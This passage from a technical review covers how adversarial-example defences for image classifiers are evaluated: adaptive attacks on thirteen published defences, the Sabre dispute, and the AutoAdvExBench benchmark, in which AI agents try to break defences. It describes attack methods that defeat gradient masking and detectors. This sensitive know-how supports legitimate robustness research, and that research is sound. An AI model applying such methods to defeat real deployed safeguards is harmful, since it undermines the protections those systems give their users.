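Carlini's paper includes Diallo and Patras's reply to an advance copy of its criticisms. Carlini had asked GPT-4 to point out flaws in their results, and they object that a language model should not judge research. They attribute the higher accuracy under attack to Sabre filtering noisier inputs more strongly, and add that clean inputs contain some noise too. They accept the theoretical limit at ε = 0.5 but note that a given attack may not find the perturbations that exist. They had used "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several attacks for each input. They considered gradient-free attacks and attacks designed specifically for Sabre to be outside their paper's scope.

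Some of this is reasonable, since an attack can miss perturbations at ε = 0.5. But if it does, the 93% reflects the attack's failure and can't support a claim of robustness. Carlini answers that "adaptive attack" already had an established meaning, and that an attacker who can compute gradients doesn't have to use them.

The reply on adversarial training is less convincing. Sabre's developers had reported about 30% accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where Carlini expected over 90%. They attribute the gap to training with 7 steps of PGD instead of 40. But the network that Wong and colleagues trained with a single step has 82.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε, so the number of steps is unlikely to explain the gap.

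The history of the code also remains unclear. According to Carlini, the inventors first said that rounding had always been part of the defence, and later said that the fourth release, which has no rounding, matched the original experiments.

### Designing an attack for each defence

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence tried to design an attack against it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether those attempts were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences to illustrate different ideas, and reported on all thirteen. For each, they read the paper, listed possible weaknesses, studied the code and tested their guesses. They then built an attack and revised it when it failed.

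The attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences, and most of the defences were no more robust than an undefended network. The teams behind twelve of them confirmed the results, and the other team did not reply. None of the attacks required a new technique. The original evaluations had mostly failed because researchers reused an attack designed for an earlier defence or gave their attack the wrong goal.

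The detector in *The Odds are Odd* shows how an attack can fail by optimising for the wrong goal. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if its logits change in an unusual way. It catches PGD examples because their confidence is abnormally high, and Carlini-Wagner examples because they are unusually close to the boundary between classes. *The Odds are Odd* also tested a version of PGD that averages over the noise, but the confidence was still too high, and the paper reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

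Tramèr and colleagues looked for examples that resemble normal images in both respects. They took a clean image x* of another class and minimised

‖Z(x′) − Z(x*)‖²

where Z(x) is the list of logits for an image x. An example with the same logits as a normal cat should look like a normal cat to a detector that examines only logits. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the examples with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. When they also averaged this new goal over the noise, the detector caught none.

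Another defence trained a separate detector for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a label and the detector for that label decides whether to accept it. The attack in the original evaluation first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes. But if the classifier picks "dog", raising the cat detector's score doesn't help the attack and uses up its budget.

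Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong class at a time, made the classifier predict it, and then raised only that class's detector score. With 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes, they cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. In a second version of the defence, where the detectors assign the label, a similar attack cut accuracy from 55% to 37%.

The original evaluation of another detector failed because its custom PGD left out the sign in the FGSM formula, making each step proportional to the gradient. When a classifier is confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be 100,000 times smaller than when it is unsure, so the attack barely changes the input. In one test, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss based on logits. This gap was far larger than usual, so Tramèr and colleagues inspected the code. Their own attack reduced accuracy to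 0% on CIFAR-10 without triggering the detector.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient at any one point is nearly meaningless. Running PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 did not help the attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations at each step. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the defence from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%, so the defence had destroyed almost all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

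No fixed set of attacks can be enough, because for any given attack, someone can build a model that blocks it without being robust. A researcher who keeps adjusting a defence until AutoAttack fails may build such a model by accident. AutoAttack also cannot test many detectors, because it searches only for inputs that the model mislabels and does not try to stop the detector from rejecting them.

### Cost, comparability and skill

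One drawback of adaptive evaluation is the work involved, most of which is the time people spend understanding the defence. Some attacks also need a lot of computation. The attack on k-winners-take-all needed two million random perturbations per image over 100 steps. But the attack on the class detectors took 900 steps per image, fewer than the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack can use, and Carlini's attacks on Sabre needed only small edits to existing code. Tramèr and colleagues advise keeping each attack as simple as possible, partly because it is much easier to find out why a simple attack has failed.

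Results from different attacks are also hard to compare. One defence may rank above another because its team attacked it less hard. Croce and Hein argued for a standard test, saying that so many defences had failed that nobody could judge a new one without an independent check. Tramèr and colleagues would instead base the evaluation on adaptive attacks and move the standard ones to an appendix.

An evaluator can use both approaches by combining standard and adaptive attacks image by image. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive results so that defences don't become fitted to AutoAttack. The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack score and the lowest known score side by side.

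The dependence on skill is harder to remove. A failed adaptive attack may only mean that the attacker overlooked something, and inventors have little incentive to break their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues could not prove that their attack on the class detectors was the best possible, but they gave reasons to think it was close. For example, doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. The best safeguard is probably to publish the code and the trained network, as Carlini's repeated attacks on Sabre show. All thirteen teams had made their code available, publicly or on request.

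### Automating the attacks

If AI agents could design these attacks, adaptive evaluation would depend less on scarce experts. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure whether agents can do this. They started from more than 600,000 papers and ended with 46 whose defences they could still run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 tidier versions of known defences from a self-study course.

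An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. A program scores the attack by checking the size of each change and the predicted label. The attack succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

The agents worked through four steps, much as a human expert would. The table shows how far the best of them, based on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got with the 51 research implementations:

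| Step | Completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
| Take an FGSM step that finds errors | 13 |
| Extend it to a successful iterative attack | 11 |

FGSM served here as a quick check that the gradient was useful. In one case, an agent had replaced a non-differentiable operation with an invented gradient that added up the pixels, and the FGSM step exposed the problem. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never worked out how to repair them, which is the skill adaptive evaluation requires. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it.

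The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Agents did much better on the tidy course versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of those but only 13% of the research implementations. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in the untidy code.

The agents had improved a few months later, when the conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and all the agents together broke 37%. These models date from the first half of 2025, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. The success rate can't be expected to reach 100%, because the collection includes some defences that use adversarial training, and the best adversarially trained networks keep well over half of their accuracy under every known attack.

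In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents more freedom by letting them repeatedly rewrite attacks on language models. The agents produced algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that automates parts of a robustness evaluation for image classifiers. The tool detected masking in 11 of 12 configurations known to have it, but this result doesn't show how often it raises false alarms.

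*Auto-ART* also uses a quick score to screen models about 30 times faster. On ten networks from RobustBench, the score ordered roughly 41 of the 45 pairs the same way as AutoAttack. The score is useful for choosing which models to test fully, but networks near the top of a leaderboard have already held up against AutoAttack and many other tests. A defence like the random ensemble, which AutoAttack itself gets wrong, would be a harder test for a screening tool.

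### FGSM and PGD in 2026

Researchers still report results for the older attacks, now often alongside AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (June 2026) tests a component added to adversarially trained networks. It reports accuracy under FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a 30-step Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, mostly at ε = 8/255. The PGD steps are ε/10, so 20 steps are just enough to cross the allowed perturbation range from one edge to the other, and 100 are more than enough. AutoAttack adds the most to this set. But MeanSparse was also an added component that scored well under AutoAttack, so an attack designed for the new component would be a more important test.

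Some researchers run only part of AutoAttack because their computing power is limited. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* runs Square Attack and the two versions of APGD on 2,500 CIFAR-10 test images, a quarter of the set, and finds accuracies about half a point above RobustBench's. This smaller test is acceptable for measuring large differences between methods. But with 2,500 images, chance alone can move a score by almost two points in either direction, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring entries on the leaderboard.

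FGSM and PGD are enough on their own when they break a defence. They are also sensible during development, when a researcher has to compare dozens of training runs.

They can even give a fair estimate for plain adversarial training. AutoAttack lowered the published CIFAR-10 accuracies of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network and Wong and colleagues' fast-trained network by only about 3 points each. But it lowered the accuracies of Wang and Zhang's two bilaterally trained networks by 29 and 40 points, although their defence also changes only the training procedure. A researcher who proposes a new training method should therefore run AutoAttack before publishing, and one who adds filters, randomness or unusual layers should also design an attack that targets them.
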